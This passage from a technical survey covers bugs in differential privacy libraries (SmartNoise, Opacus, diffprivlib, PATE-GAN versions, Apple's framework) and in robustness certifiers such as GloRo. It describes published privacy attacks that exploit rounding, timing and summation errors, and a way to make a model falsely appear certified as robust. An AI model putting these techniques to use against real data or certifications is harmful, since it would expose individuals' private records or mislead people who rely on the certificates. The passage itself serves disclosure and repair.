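This version of the test assumes that the noise steps work correctly. A second version is for steps that a programmer does not trust. It runs each step many times on the two recorded inputs, estimates its privacy loss, and adds up the losses of all the steps. Testing each step separately takes far fewer samples than auditing the whole program.

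### Wrong sensitivity and missing noise

SmartNoise, a toolkit that Microsoft developed with the OpenDP project, can publish the covariance of a table's columns, which measures how they vary together. The covariance function limits every value to a stated range and stores the limited values in a new variable. It calculates the sensitivity for the limited values but computes the covariance from the original ones. Suppose the stated range for age is 0 to 100 and one record's age was mistyped as 10,000. That record can change the result far more than the noise can hide.

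Private-PGM, a package for making synthetic data, had an error in its implementation of an algorithm called JAM. The algorithm uses the exponential mechanism to choose which statistics to measure, scoring each one by the difference between two error terms. When one record replaces another, one count in a table can fall by 1 and another can rise by 1, so each error term can change by 2. If one term rises while the other falls, the score can change by 4. The code used 2 as the maximum change, which can double the real epsilon of this step. The researchers' original code had the correct value of 4, and someone seems to have introduced the mistake when moving the algorithm into the package.

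Diffprivlib, IBM's privacy library, adds too little noise in linear regression, apparently because of a copying error. The noise depends on the largest squared value that a column can contain, so the code must check both ends of the column's range, but it uses the lower end twice. For a column that ranges from 0 to 100, it calculates a sensitivity of 0 instead of 10,000 for the squared term and adds no noise to it.

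The noise could also disappear in Synthcity, a library for synthetic data. Its version of an algorithm called PrivBayes sets the scale of the Laplace noise to

$$\frac{2(d-K)}{n\,\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of columns, $n$ is the number of records and $K$ is the number of other columns on which a column may depend. With 10 columns, 1,000 records, an epsilon of 1 and a $K$ of 3, the scale is 0.014. Nothing in the code stops a user from setting $K$ to 10. The scale is then zero, and the program releases the exact values.

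### Errors in counting the budget

The synthetic data engine of the company MOSTLY AI can use twice the privacy budget it reports. For a numeric column, it can run one private step to estimate the range and another to find the values that are not rare. Each step adds noise calibrated to the full $\varepsilon$. When a column needs both steps, which can happen if it has few distinct values, the total is $2\varepsilon$, but the program reports $\varepsilon$.

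An accounting error in SmartNoise SQL, the toolkit's database interface, had the opposite effect and overstated the privacy loss. One of its formulas for the total privacy loss of many queries should contain $\ln(1/\delta)$, but the code omits the logarithm. For a delta of $10^{-5}$, the program therefore uses 100,000 instead of about 11.5. The resulting bound is so large that the program always falls back on a simpler, more cautious one. The reported epsilon is still valid, but users run out of budget too early. The test found this error because the estimated privacy loss was far below the reported one.

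### Private facts in public code

In several other bugs, the program reads a fact from the private data and uses it as if it were public. These bugs are unrelated to the amount of noise.

Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, divides the gradients by the expected batch size, which it computes from the number of records. Opacus uses the add/remove convention, under which the number of records is private. Removing one record changes the divisor used in every training step. The change is 1% for a dataset of 100 records and 0.0001% for a million, so Cebere and colleagues consider this a violation for small datasets. Under substitution it would not be a violation, because neighboring datasets have the same size.

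Lu and colleagues found a related leak in Diffprivlib in 2022. The library's naive Bayes classifier published a noisy count for each class, but adjusted the counts so that they added up to the exact number of records. Anyone who added them up could tell whether the dataset had 500 records or 501, whatever the epsilon. Lu and colleagues recommended publishing only the proportions of the classes. They also measured a higher epsilon than stated for the library's random forests, but this turned out to be a misunderstanding, because they had replaced a record, while the library's epsilon covered only adding or removing one.

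Diffprivlib's logistic regression reads the list of possible classes from the data. If only one patient has a rare diagnosis, the model includes that diagnosis only when the patient is in the data. The dpmm library makes a similar mistake with numbers, since it takes a column's range from its largest value unless the user specifies the range. In both cases the remedy is to have the user supply the information, or to estimate it with noise and count the estimate against the privacy budget.

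Sometimes private data determines which part of a program runs. Synthcity's PrivBayes uses the exponential mechanism to privately choose a pair of related columns, but then looks up the exact strength of their relationship and discards the link if the value is at or below a threshold. The structure of the resulting model can therefore reveal whether the exact value is above the threshold. MOSTLY AI's engine calls one of its differentially private routines only if some sequence in the data has a length other than 1, so someone who learns that the routine ran also learns that such a sequence exists.

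The record-and-replay test detects these leaks as a difference between the two runs, but that difference alone does not give the real epsilon. A leak can be as serious as revealing something about one patient with certainty, or as minor as a tiny shift in a divisor. With all of these bugs, the published proof no longer applies to the program.

### How far the results go

The total of 13 does not match the paper's summary table, which marks 12 faults. One of those 12 is the overcautious formula in SmartNoise SQL, which does not violate anyone's privacy. The counts may differ because Cebere and colleagues describe two places where MOSTLY AI's engine branches on private data, but the table has only one mark for them. Not every problem was new, since Cebere had reported a similar issue in Opacus in 2022.

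The libraries probably contain more bugs than the study lists. Cebere and colleagues stopped auditing each implementation once they found a bug in it, and they describe their results as illustrations, not a complete catalog. They found no violations in JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy or PipelineDP, or in the parts of OpenDP and Google's privacy library that they tested. But a clean result covers only the datasets and code paths that the test used. A programmer also has to mark by hand which values should stay the same in the test's two runs, and can forget one. The test cannot handle programs that take their randomness from special hardware or spread the work over many machines, so the study left out some libraries, including Tumult Analytics. It also does not check for the rounding errors that can occur inside an otherwise correct noise step.

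A comparison across libraries suggests that the failures usually came from the implementations rather than the algorithms. Cebere and colleagues tested four implementations of AIM, an algorithm for generating synthetic data. Those in Synthcity, Private-PGM and OpenDP passed, but the one in dpmm failed because of how it determined each column's range.

A separate test with unusual inputs went worse. Computers use a value called NaN, "not a number", for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so a program that replaces values above 100 with 100 will leave a NaN unchanged. The NaN can then spread through all later calculations into the published result and reveal that someone's record contained it. Many of the tested programs crashed or passed such values on, and only Google's library handled them correctly throughout.

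Cebere and colleagues reported the bugs to the maintainers and gave them 60 days before publishing the details. In a blog post about the study, the researchers write that the maintainers of several libraries have agreed to run the new test whenever someone changes the code. Opacus still had the problem when the post was published.

### Six versions of PATE-GAN

*The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) examined six public versions of a single algorithm, whereas the 2026 study tested many algorithms, most of them in one or two versions. Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar published PATE-GAN in 2019, and it is among the most popular methods for making private synthetic data. Ganev and colleagues found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs, and every version leaked more information than its privacy guarantee allowed.

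PATE-GAN splits the private data into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. A generator produces artificial records, and the teachers vote on whether each record looks real. The program adds Laplace noise to the vote counts and passes only the noisy result to a "student" model, from which the generator learns. The privacy argument depends on the split because each person's record is in only one part and can therefore influence only one teacher and change only one vote.

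| Version | Privacy violations | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| First release, 2019 | 6 | No teachers; no tracking of the budget; uses exact label counts |
| Update, 2021 | 3 | All teachers get the same part of the data; wrong noise scale |
| Synthcity | 3 | Every teacher sees all the data; accountant understates epsilon |
| Alan Turing Institute | 4 | No teachers; no tracking of the budget |
| Borealis AI | 2 | Reads value ranges from the data; accountant overstates epsilon |
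| SmartNoise | 1 | Accountant overstates epsilon |

Some of the algorithm's inventors wrote the first three of the six versions. Two of the six do not implement the algorithm, because they train a single model on all the data. Synthcity's version trains several teachers but draws new records for them in every round, so each teacher is eventually trained on all the data. One person's data can then influence every teacher's vote, while the noise is only enough to hide that person's influence on a single vote.

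Some of the errors are tiny. The first release uses `^` for powers when it calculates the noise, but Python writes powers as `**` and uses `^` for a different operation, so `10^5` gives 15 instead of 100,000. The version from the Alan Turing Institute multiplies where it should divide.

The 2021 update adds Laplace noise of scale $\lambda$ where the accounting requires $1/\lambda$. The error is easy to miss because the two are equal at the default setting, $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the value Ganev and colleagues used in their tests, the noise scale is a million times too small. The confusion goes back to the PATE-GAN paper, which defines the noise scale as $\lambda$ but takes its accounting formula from an earlier paper where the scale is $1/\lambda$.

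Ganev and colleagues audited all six versions at a claimed epsilon of 1, using attacks that used only the synthetic data. One test used a tiny artificial dataset designed to make leaks visible. The other used real medical records of 858 patients and tried to detect whether one of these patients was in the training data. The measured epsilon was far above 1 for every version in both tests, although the number of runs limited the highest measurable value to about 4.7. The second test is more worrying because neither the patient's record nor the attacker's access was artificial.

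The result for SmartNoise is puzzling because its only listed fault, the same missing logarithm in the accountant as in SmartNoise SQL, makes the reported epsilon too high. By itself, that should make the program safer than reported. Ganev and colleagues suspect that the privacy analysis of PATE-GAN may be at fault. The accounting formula from the earlier paper is valid only if the teachers' vote is clear enough. The PATE-GAN paper omits this condition and treats a factor of 2 inconsistently. If these gaps explain the leak, the guarantee is wrong, and even a program without errors would not satisfy it. Ganev and colleagues left that question to future work.

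Ganev and colleagues also could not reproduce the published accuracy with any of the six versions. Jordon and colleagues had trained classifiers on the synthetic data and scored them on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They reported 0.874 for a dataset of credit card transactions, only 0.17% of which are fraudulent. Ganev and colleagues got 0.5 from the first release when they ran it without the exact number of fraudulent transactions in the training data. The code was written to take that number as an input, and when they supplied it, they got 0.876. Supplying the exact count reduced the average shortfall from the published accuracy across four datasets from about 25% to 3%. The published accuracy may therefore have depended on private information that the privacy budget did not cover.

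In June 2024, Ganev and colleagues sent the developers of all six versions the exact lines of code and possible corrections. By February 2025, nobody had fixed any of the bugs. Synthcity and SmartNoise's synthetic data package each had more than 4,500 downloads a month at the time.

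## Rounding and timing errors in differential privacy

Most of the bugs in the previous section were in the code around the noise. The noise itself can also be faulty, even in a program that follows the textbook exactly, because the privacy proof applies to real numbers and computers round them. Between 2012 and 2022, researchers found rounding errors in nearly every public privacy library. Several of the fixes also had rounding or timing problems.

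### Gaps in Laplace noise

The textbook way to draw Laplace noise is to pick a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and compute $\pm\lambda \ln U$, where $\lambda$ is the noise scale and the sign is random. The noise could take any real value if $U$ could be any real number in that range, but the random number generator picks $U$ from a finite list, such as the multiples of $2^{-53}$. The logarithm spaces these values unevenly, and rounding then maps several values of $U$ to the same noise value and leaves gaps, which are numbers that the computer can store but never draws as noise.

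The gaps are harmful only because they can fall in different places for neighboring datasets. The program adds the noise to the true answer, so the gaps move when the answer changes. Desfontaines explains this with a toy number grid in *Tiny bits matter*. In a similar example, a computer can store only multiples of 0.25 between 2 and 4 and multiples of 0.5 between 4 and 8. Its random numbers are $\frac18, \frac28, \ldots, 1$. With a scale of 1, the noise has only eight possible sizes: 0, 0.13, 0.29, 0.47, 0.69, 0.98, 1.39 and 2.08. The table shows which noise would produce three of the possible results.

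| Published value | If the true count is 3 | If the true count is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | Noise of −0.69 | Impossible (needs −1.875 to −1.625) |
| 3.5 | Noise of +0.47 | Noise of −0.47 |
| 5.5 | Impossible (needs +2.25 to +2.75) | Noise of +1.39 |

Anyone who sees 2.25 knows that the count was not 4, so no finite epsilon is large enough, as with the sparse vector variant that had no query noise. Allowing a delta would help only if it were at least as large as the total probability of all such revealing values.

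In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (2012), Mironov showed that in double precision, a single noisy output often rules out one of two possible true counts. For counts of 0 and 1 and noise scales up to 3, this happened in at least 35% of cases. More noise does not solve the problem. For counts of 100 and 101 and a nominal epsilon of one millionth, it still happened in almost 40% of cases.

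All four public general-purpose systems of the time (PINQ, Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT) drew their noise in this way. Airavat's released code had only a placeholder for the noise, so Mironov used the library that its developers had used for their reported results. In a test against PINQ, Mironov recovered all 18,000 records in a database with fewer than 1,000 queries and a total epsilon below one millionth.

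### The snapping mechanism and its cost

Rounding the noise before adding it, so that its last digits reveal nothing, can weaken privacy further. If the noise is always an even number, for example, an odd result shows that the true count is odd. Mironov showed that privacy also fails when the noise can equal any number the computer can store. A true count of 1 gives a result near 0 only if the noise is near −1. Storable numbers are farther apart there than near 0, so a true count of 1 cannot produce some of the small results that a true count of 0 can.

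Mironov's own repair, the snapping mechanism, rounds after the addition:

1. Limit the true answer to a range from $-B$ to $B$.
2. Add Laplace noise of scale $\lambda$, drawn with carefully rounded arithmetic.
3. Round the sum to the nearest multiple of $\Lambda$, the smallest power of 2 that is at least $\lambda$.
4. Limit the result to the same range again.

The possible outputs are now the same for every dataset. Each one also corresponds to a wide range of random numbers, so rounding errors at the ends of that range hardly change its probability. Mironov proved that for a query with sensitivity 1 the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with

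$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon + 2^{-49} B\,\varepsilon,$$

as long as $B$ is between $\lambda$ and $2^{46}\lambda$. With an epsilon of 0.5 and a $B$ of one million, the increase is less than a billionth. Susag and Hsu (2026), in *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, have since confirmed the guarantee by computer for a low-precision version and one pair of inputs.

The main drawback is reduced accuracy. At an epsilon of 0.5, the noise scale is 2, so the hospital can publish only even counts, and rounding adds an error of up to 1. At an epsilon of 0.1, it can publish only multiples of 16, with an extra error of up to 8. The hospital also has to choose $B$ in advance, and a range that is too narrow distorts the results.

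### Gaussian noise and private training

Snapping was designed for Laplace noise, but DP-SGD and many other programs use Gaussian noise. Computers generate Gaussian noise by different and more complicated methods, some of which turn two random numbers into two noise values at once, so it was unclear whether Mironov's finding applied. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) showed that it does for the samplers in NumPy, PyTorch and the programming language Go. These samplers also start from a finite list of random numbers, and some noise values cannot be produced from any numbers on the list.

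Jin and colleagues tested the samplers on a private count from a dataset of 1,000 borrowers. With Go's sampler, at least 76% of the outputs pointed to one of two neighboring datasets, and at least 99% of these pointed to the right one. With NumPy and PyTorch, the share that pointed to one dataset ranged from 1.7% to 92.8%, depending on the settings, and at least 89% of these pointed to the right one.

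They also tested DP-SGD in Opacus on images of handwritten digits. The observer saw the noisy gradient of one batch and had to decide which of two known batches had produced it. When one batch contained images of only one digit and the other was the same except for one image replaced by a zero, the observer was right up to 92.56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The observer's accuracy rose as noise was added, although more noise should make the task harder. When the swapped image resembled the rest of the batch, the observer did no better than chance.

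Rounding can also cause privacy failures in other algorithms. Ilvento found in 2020 that it can break the exponential mechanism, and proposed a version that uses exact arithmetic with powers of 2. According to *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026), Ding and colleagues found a similar problem in 2025 with "noisy max", which adds noise to several scores and reports only which noisy score is highest.

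### Repairs that fixed only the noise

Library developers mostly avoided the published repairs because some were complicated, worked for only one kind of noise or made results less accurate. IBM's diffprivlib instead combined several random samples into each noise value, so that nobody could feasibly work backward from the result. IBM's *Releases* page announced that the noise was "now securely sampled". SmartNoise Core and OpenDP used high-precision arithmetic to draw noise without gaps.

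*Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2022) showed that both approaches failed because the final addition leaks information however good the noise is. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and draws noise of 0.0123. If the true count is 0, the program publishes 0.0123. If the true count is 1, it can never publish that number. The noise would have to be −0.9877, but the computer can store only −0.988 and −0.987, so the nearest results are 0.012 and 0.013.

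In double precision, adding noise to 1 always gives a multiple of $2^{-53}$, while adding noise to 0 can give a number that isn't one. With a noise scale of 1, about 25% of the outputs that the three libraries gave for a count of 0 were impossible for a count of 1. Mironov had used the same comparison in 2012 to reject gap-free noise as a fix.

The problem also appeared in a function for medians and other quantiles, which privately chooses an interval and then returns a random number inside it. In SmartNoise Core, users had to turn on floating-point noise through a setting that came with a warning about the risk, but the quantile function ran even with the setting off. SmartNoise SQL turned the setting on by default without warning users.

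Haney and colleagues proposed a repair called interval refining, which draws the noisy answer directly instead of adding noise to the true answer. Suppose the true count is 100, the noise scale is 2 and, to keep the example short, the computer can store only whole numbers. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly picks one half at random. After each pick, it calculates which noisy answers belong to the remaining interval:

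| Remaining interval for $U$ | Noisy answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | Above 100 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 100 to 101.39 |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 100.58 to 101.39 |

Every number in the last range rounds to 101, so the program can stop and publish 101 without computing the exact noisy answer, which may have infinitely many digits. The result has the same distribution as an exact Laplace draw rounded afterward. Rounding a private answer is post-processing, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, so the original proof still applies.

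The intervals must be correct for this to work, so the program calculates them with software that tracks its own rounding errors. If an interval is too wide, the program only needs another round. The implementation picks 63 random binary digits per round and produces about 30,000 values per second. In a test of 20 million draws, 98% finished in one round and none needed more than two.

Haney and colleagues warn against inserting the method unchanged into more complex algorithms such as the sparse vector technique, whose proofs may rely on properties that rounded noise lacks. A modified form can still be useful there. For example, a program can find the highest of several noisy scores by refining all their intervals until one lies entirely above the others.

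### Whole-number noise and its running time

Another way to avoid rounding is to draw only whole numbers and use exact arithmetic. Canonne and colleagues described such methods for discrete versions of Laplace and Gaussian noise in 2020, and Google's library also built its Laplace noise from whole numbers. Jin and colleagues found that both leaked information through their running time.

The code released with Canonne and colleagues' work draws noise by repeating a random trial until it succeeds. The number of failures determines the size of the noise, so large noise takes longer to draw. Google's program used a search instead, but that also took longer for large values. An observer who estimates the size of the noise from the running time can get close to the true answer by adding that amount to the published answer or subtracting it.

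Jin and colleagues tested this on the total credit of the same 1,000 borrowers, with each person's contribution capped at 5,000. By combining the published total with the running time, they identified the correct one of two neighboring datasets 69% of the time at an epsilon of 1, and up to 99.65% of the time at larger values. The theorem for discrete noise is still correct, but it covers only the published number, not the running time.

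The timing differences are a few millionths of a second, so the observer needs precise measurements, for instance from another program on the same machine. The leak is also hard to detect if the rest of the calculation takes much longer, or if the program draws many noise values at once, as DP-SGD does. Google generated discrete Gaussian noise with another method, which did not have the problem.

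A program can hide its running time by always waiting until a fixed limit, which made the calculation 10.5% slower in the test on borrowers' credit. The program can also draw the noise in advance. More recent work, such as *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025), looks for algorithms that take a fixed time by design.

Another drawback of discrete noise for private training is that many privacy calculations for DP-SGD apply only to continuous Gaussian noise. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism* points out that their guarantees do not automatically carry over to the discrete version. Accuracy is less of an obstacle, since Jin and colleagues trained equally accurate digit classifiers with discrete noise when the grid was fine enough.

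### Sums that change too much

Even perfect noise does not give the promised privacy if there is too little of it. A program adds too little when it underestimates the sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the result. If every value is between 0 and 10, adding or removing one person should change a sum by at most 10. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) showed that the sum a computer calculates can change by far more.

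Whole numbers can overflow. An 8-bit counter stores numbers from 0 to 255, so one more visit after 255 resets it to 0, and the sensitivity is 255 instead of 1. The same happens with 64-bit numbers when the permitted values are large enough. In one example, the real sensitivity was more than 65,000 times the textbook value.

A single rounding can make a floating-point sum depend more on one person's value than the textbook sensitivity allows. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and all values are between 11.6 and 11.8. Eight values of 11.6 add up to exactly 92.8. If the ninth is also 11.6, the sum is 104.4, which the computer stores as 104. If the ninth is 11.8, the sum is 104.6, which it stores as 105. One person's value has changed the result by 1, but the program sets its noise using the textbook sensitivity of 0.2, so it adds only a fifth of the noise needed. In binary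 arithmetic, Casacuberta and colleagues constructed datasets of $n$ records for which the textbook sensitivity is too low by a factor of $n-1$.

The order of the records can matter even more. Take 16,777,216 records with the value 1 and 8,388,608 records with the value 2. A program that uses 32-bit floating point and adds the ones first gets the correct total, 33,554,432. If it adds the twos first, it reaches 16,777,216 before it starts on the ones. The next number it can store is 2 higher, so each added 1 is lost to rounding and the total stays at 16,777,216, nearly 17 million too low.

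Mironov had noticed a related problem in 2012, with an example in which changing one input by 1 changed a sum by 129. Mironov suggested Kahan summation, which keeps track of rounding errors, but this part of the paper went largely unnoticed. Kahan summation reduces the errors that build up over many additions, but Casacuberta and colleagues showed that it cannot prevent the large jump from a single rounding, because the final sum still has to fit into a limited number of digits.

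Researchers tested these failures on the libraries of Google, IBM and OpenDP, and on two research systems, Chorus and PINQ. In one experiment with a claimed epsilon of 0.5, they correctly identified which of two neighboring datasets the program had used in all but 3 of 20,000 runs.

The right repair depends on the kind of data. If the number of records is public, a program can check in advance that the sum cannot overflow. For floating-point values, it can add the largest possible rounding error to the sensitivity, or it can convert every value to a whole number of small units, such as cents, and add discrete noise to the total before converting back. If the order of the records might reveal something, the program can shuffle them before summing.

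### How serious the leaks are

In the blog post *Don't use diffprivlib*, Desfontaines argues that rounding leaks in the noise are worse than timing leaks. Rounding leaks can reveal a fact about a person with certainty, even if the attacker cannot influence the data and the programmer is trustworthy. The leak is in a number's last digits, so a report that gives only a few decimals shows little of it, but a program that returns the full number to an analyst exposes all of it.

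The results for DP-SGD matter most in federated learning, where many devices or institutions train a model together and send their noisy gradients to a central server. Jin and colleagues tested an observer who sees those gradients, as the server does. They did not show that someone with only the finished model could learn anything from rounding.

The errors in sums arise only with unusual data that rarely occur by chance. Casacuberta and colleagues therefore see the immediate danger in query systems that let outsiders apply their own functions to the records before summing them. They consider one-off publications less exposed but note that other attacks may exist once the guarantee fails.

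### Which software still has the problem

The table gives the latest published status of each program. It draws partly on a 2023 talk by Desfontaines and Haney, *How to break, then fix, differential privacy on finite computers*. Both worked on Tumult Analytics, one of the libraries they compared.

| Software | Problem | Latest published status |
|---|---|---|
| Airavat, Fuzz, GUPT | Gaps in Laplace noise | Vulnerable in 2012 |
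| PINQ | Gaps in Laplace noise; sums | Maintainers responded to the report on sums in 2022 |
| Chorus | Rounding when adding noise; sums | Maintainers responded to the report on sums in 2022 |
| SmartNoise Core | Rounding when adding noise; sums | Discontinued without a fix |
| OpenDP | Rounding when adding noise; sums | Reworked in version 0.5 |
| Google's library | Timing of Laplace noise; sums | Noise values safe in 2023; maintainers responded to both reports |
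| Opacus | Gaps in Gaussian noise; sums | Developers proposed a fix for the noise in 2021 |
| diffprivlib | Rounding when adding noise; sums | Snapping available for Laplace noise; no general fix announced |
| Tumult Analytics | None reported in its noise | Uses interval refining |

OpenDP rewrote its sums in version 0.5 to account for finite-precision arithmetic and switched its Laplace and Gaussian noise to discrete sampling.

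Diffprivlib has changed less. Haney and colleagues reported the problem to IBM in November 2021, and Desfontaines wrote more than three years later that the vulnerable code was still there. By then, another tool had copied the method. Diffprivlib's maintainers replied that they had never intended the library for production use and that they expected to add a repair they had published in 2024. In October 2026, IBM's *Diffprivlib v0.6* page described the library as "intended for research and education purposes only". It cited the 2024 paper but did not announce that the repair had been added.

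The same errors reached widely used products. In *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined the software Apple uses to collect usage data from its customers' devices. In the two versions of macOS they tested, every audited mechanism that relied on floating-point noise failed its advertised guarantee, because Apple used samplers with known weaknesses. Apple has not published the source code, so the researchers had to reconstruct the mechanisms from the installed programs.

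Avoiding floating point is not always enough to protect privacy. In secure multi-party computation, several organizations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, often using fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. According to *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026), a line of work on drawing continuous noise in these systems does not account for the weaknesses of fixed-point arithmetic.

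## Logic errors in robustness certifiers and verifiers

Programs that certify robustness contain bugs too, and users cannot tell by looking at a certificate whether it is false. Researchers have documented such bugs in GloRo, a certifier for image classifiers, and in several general-purpose verifiers.

### How GloRo certifies a prediction

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced GloRo, which uses the Lipschitz check from the first section with a separate constant for each pair of classes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes the two-stage calculation.

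The first stage runs once per network and computes the constants. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $M_k$, and every layer except the last then replaces negative values with zero. That replacement never moves two vectors farther apart, so a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the norm $\|M_k\|$, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. The last layer has one row of weights $w_i$ for each class $i$. In a network with $n$ layers, the constant for classes $i$ and $j$ is

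$$L_{ij} = \|w_j - w_i\| \cdot \|M_1\| \cdot \|M_2\| \cdots \|M_{n-1}\|.$$

The second stage checks each prediction. If class $j$ has the highest score $y_j$ and the radius is $r$, GloRo adds an artificial class $\perp$, which stands for "not certified", with the score

$$y_\perp = \max_{i \ne j}\,(y_i + r L_{ij}).$$

GloRo certifies the prediction only if $y_j$ is higher than $y_\perp$. In the earlier example, the scores are 4.0 and 2.5 and the constant is 3. The artificial class scores 3.7 at a radius of 0.4 and 4.3 at a radius of 0.6, so GloRo certifies the prediction only for the smaller radius.

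### Constants that are too small

GloRo estimates the norm of each matrix $M$ by power iteration. The program starts with a random vector $v$ and repeatedly multiplies it by $M^{\top}M$, dividing the result by its length each time to keep the numbers from growing out of range. Each multiplication turns the vector further toward the direction that $M$ stretches most. The program then computes $\|Mv\|/\|v\|$ as its estimate of the norm.

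To avoid dividing by zero, the programmers added $10^{-9}$ to the length. This makes almost no difference if the length is around 1, but it matters for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues give the example of a layer with a single weight of $10^{-5}$. Multiplying by $M^{\top}M$ shrinks a vector of length 1 to $10^{-10}$. Dividing by $10^{-10} + 10^{-9}$ then gives a length of only 0.09 instead of 1, and each of the next steps shrinks it about tenfold. The program ends up estimating the layer's norm at 0.0000094, about 6% too low.

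The error can become much larger. Halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves a network's predictions and its true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to the last two layers of an MNIST classifier that had not been trained to be robust and that classified 98.45% of the test images correctly. GloRo then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. But for 8,682 of the certified images, they found a change within that radius that flipped the prediction, so the true figure is at most 13.18%.

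Someone could use this bug to publish a model that appears far more robust than it is, but it is much less clear that the bug has affected honest users. Tobler and colleagues trained three models with GloRo's training method and computed reliable constants for them with a certifier they had verified by machine-checked proof. The share of certified test images fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. They conclude that GloRo is good enough for training robust networks, but that people should not rely on its certificates in safety-critical systems.

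### Certificates for tied scores

The second bug is in the check of individual predictions. When GloRo's code computes $y_\perp$, it leaves out every class whose score equals the winning score, but it should leave out only the winning class.

Suppose three classes score 2, 2 and 1, every constant is 3 and the radius is 0.2. The second class could reach 2.6, so $y_\perp$ should be 2.6 and GloRo should reject the prediction. Because of the tie, the code ignores the second class and sets $y_\perp$ to 1.6, the most the third class could reach. It therefore certifies a prediction that a tiny change to the input could flip. If all the scores are equal, the code has no class left to compare, so it sets $y_\perp$ to minus infinity and certifies the prediction at any radius.

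Exact ties should be rare for ordinary images, but an attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces one. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for models trained on three standard image datasets. They reported both bugs on the project's public issue tracker, but their paper does not mention a response from the developers. They also found that rounding can make GloRo compute a constant of zero.

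### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Even without bugs, power iteration is the wrong method for a certifier. A matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector, but power iteration estimates the norm from one vector, whose factor can never be higher and is usually lower. Stopping early therefore gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. According to Tobler and colleagues, certifiers without machine-checked proofs often rely on such methods.

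Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues published in 2023, approaches the norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is easy to compute and never smaller than the true norm. Starting from $M_0 = M$, the program repeatedly computes

$$M_{i+1} = M_i^{\top} M_i, \qquad \|M\| \le \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

Each step squares the true norm, so the program takes $n$ square roots at the end to undo this. The steps also make the largest stretching factor dominate the others, which tightens the bound.

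The matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

stretches the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is 3. The table compares the two methods, with power iteration starting from the vector $(0.1, 1)$.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.98 | 3.00006 |
| 3 | 2.9997 | 3.000000004 |

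Suppose this is the only layer that stretches distances, and the winning score leads by 1.5. The correct radius is then 1.5/3 = 0.5. After one step of power iteration, the program would certify a radius of 1.5/2.14 = 0.70. That certificate is false if, for example, the lead is $3x_1 - 1.5$ and the input has $x_1 = 1$, because the prediction flips once $x_1$ falls below 0.5. After one step of Gram iteration, the program would certify a radius of 0.498, which is valid but slightly smaller than the correct one.

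Running power iteration for more steps reduces its error but does not make its estimate an upper bound. If the starting vector is $(0, 1)$, the estimate stays at 1. A random starting vector is very unlikely to be exactly like this, but it can be close and need many steps. Errors also multiply across layers, so if the norms of eight layers are each 1% too low, their product is about 8% too low.

The proof requires an upper bound for every layer, so an underestimate for any layer invalidates the proof. In practice, the certificate is often still true because, as Brau and colleagues note, the product of the layers' constants is usually loose enough to absorb a small error.

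Gram iteration is slower because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector, so Tobler and colleagues see a use for both methods. Training needs a new estimate after every change to the weights, and nobody relies on certificates at that stage, so a fast approximation is fine. After training, a program needs to compute reliable constants only once, because it can reuse them for every prediction.

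### How a competition detects wrong answers

GloRo works only with its own kind of certificate, but a general-purpose verifier accepts many networks and properties. Given a network and a property, it reports that the property holds, returns an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. Researchers have compared these verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

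A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and giving up scores zero. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. The organizers run the network on that input. If the output violates the property, every tool that claimed a proof is wrong. Otherwise, the tool that reported the violation is wrong.

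Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that, with this procedure, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. They therefore scored the competition twice, first accepting only exact violations and then also accepting near misses of up to one millionth.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that, under the rule introduced for 2026, a counterexample counts against other tools only if it violates the property exactly in a fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns points for the tool that found it. Such a near miss can contradict a valid proof, because a property may hold exactly and still fail when relaxed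 slightly.

The table shows the wrong answers in the main part of each competition. A dash means that the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, exact violations only | 2025, near misses accepted | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
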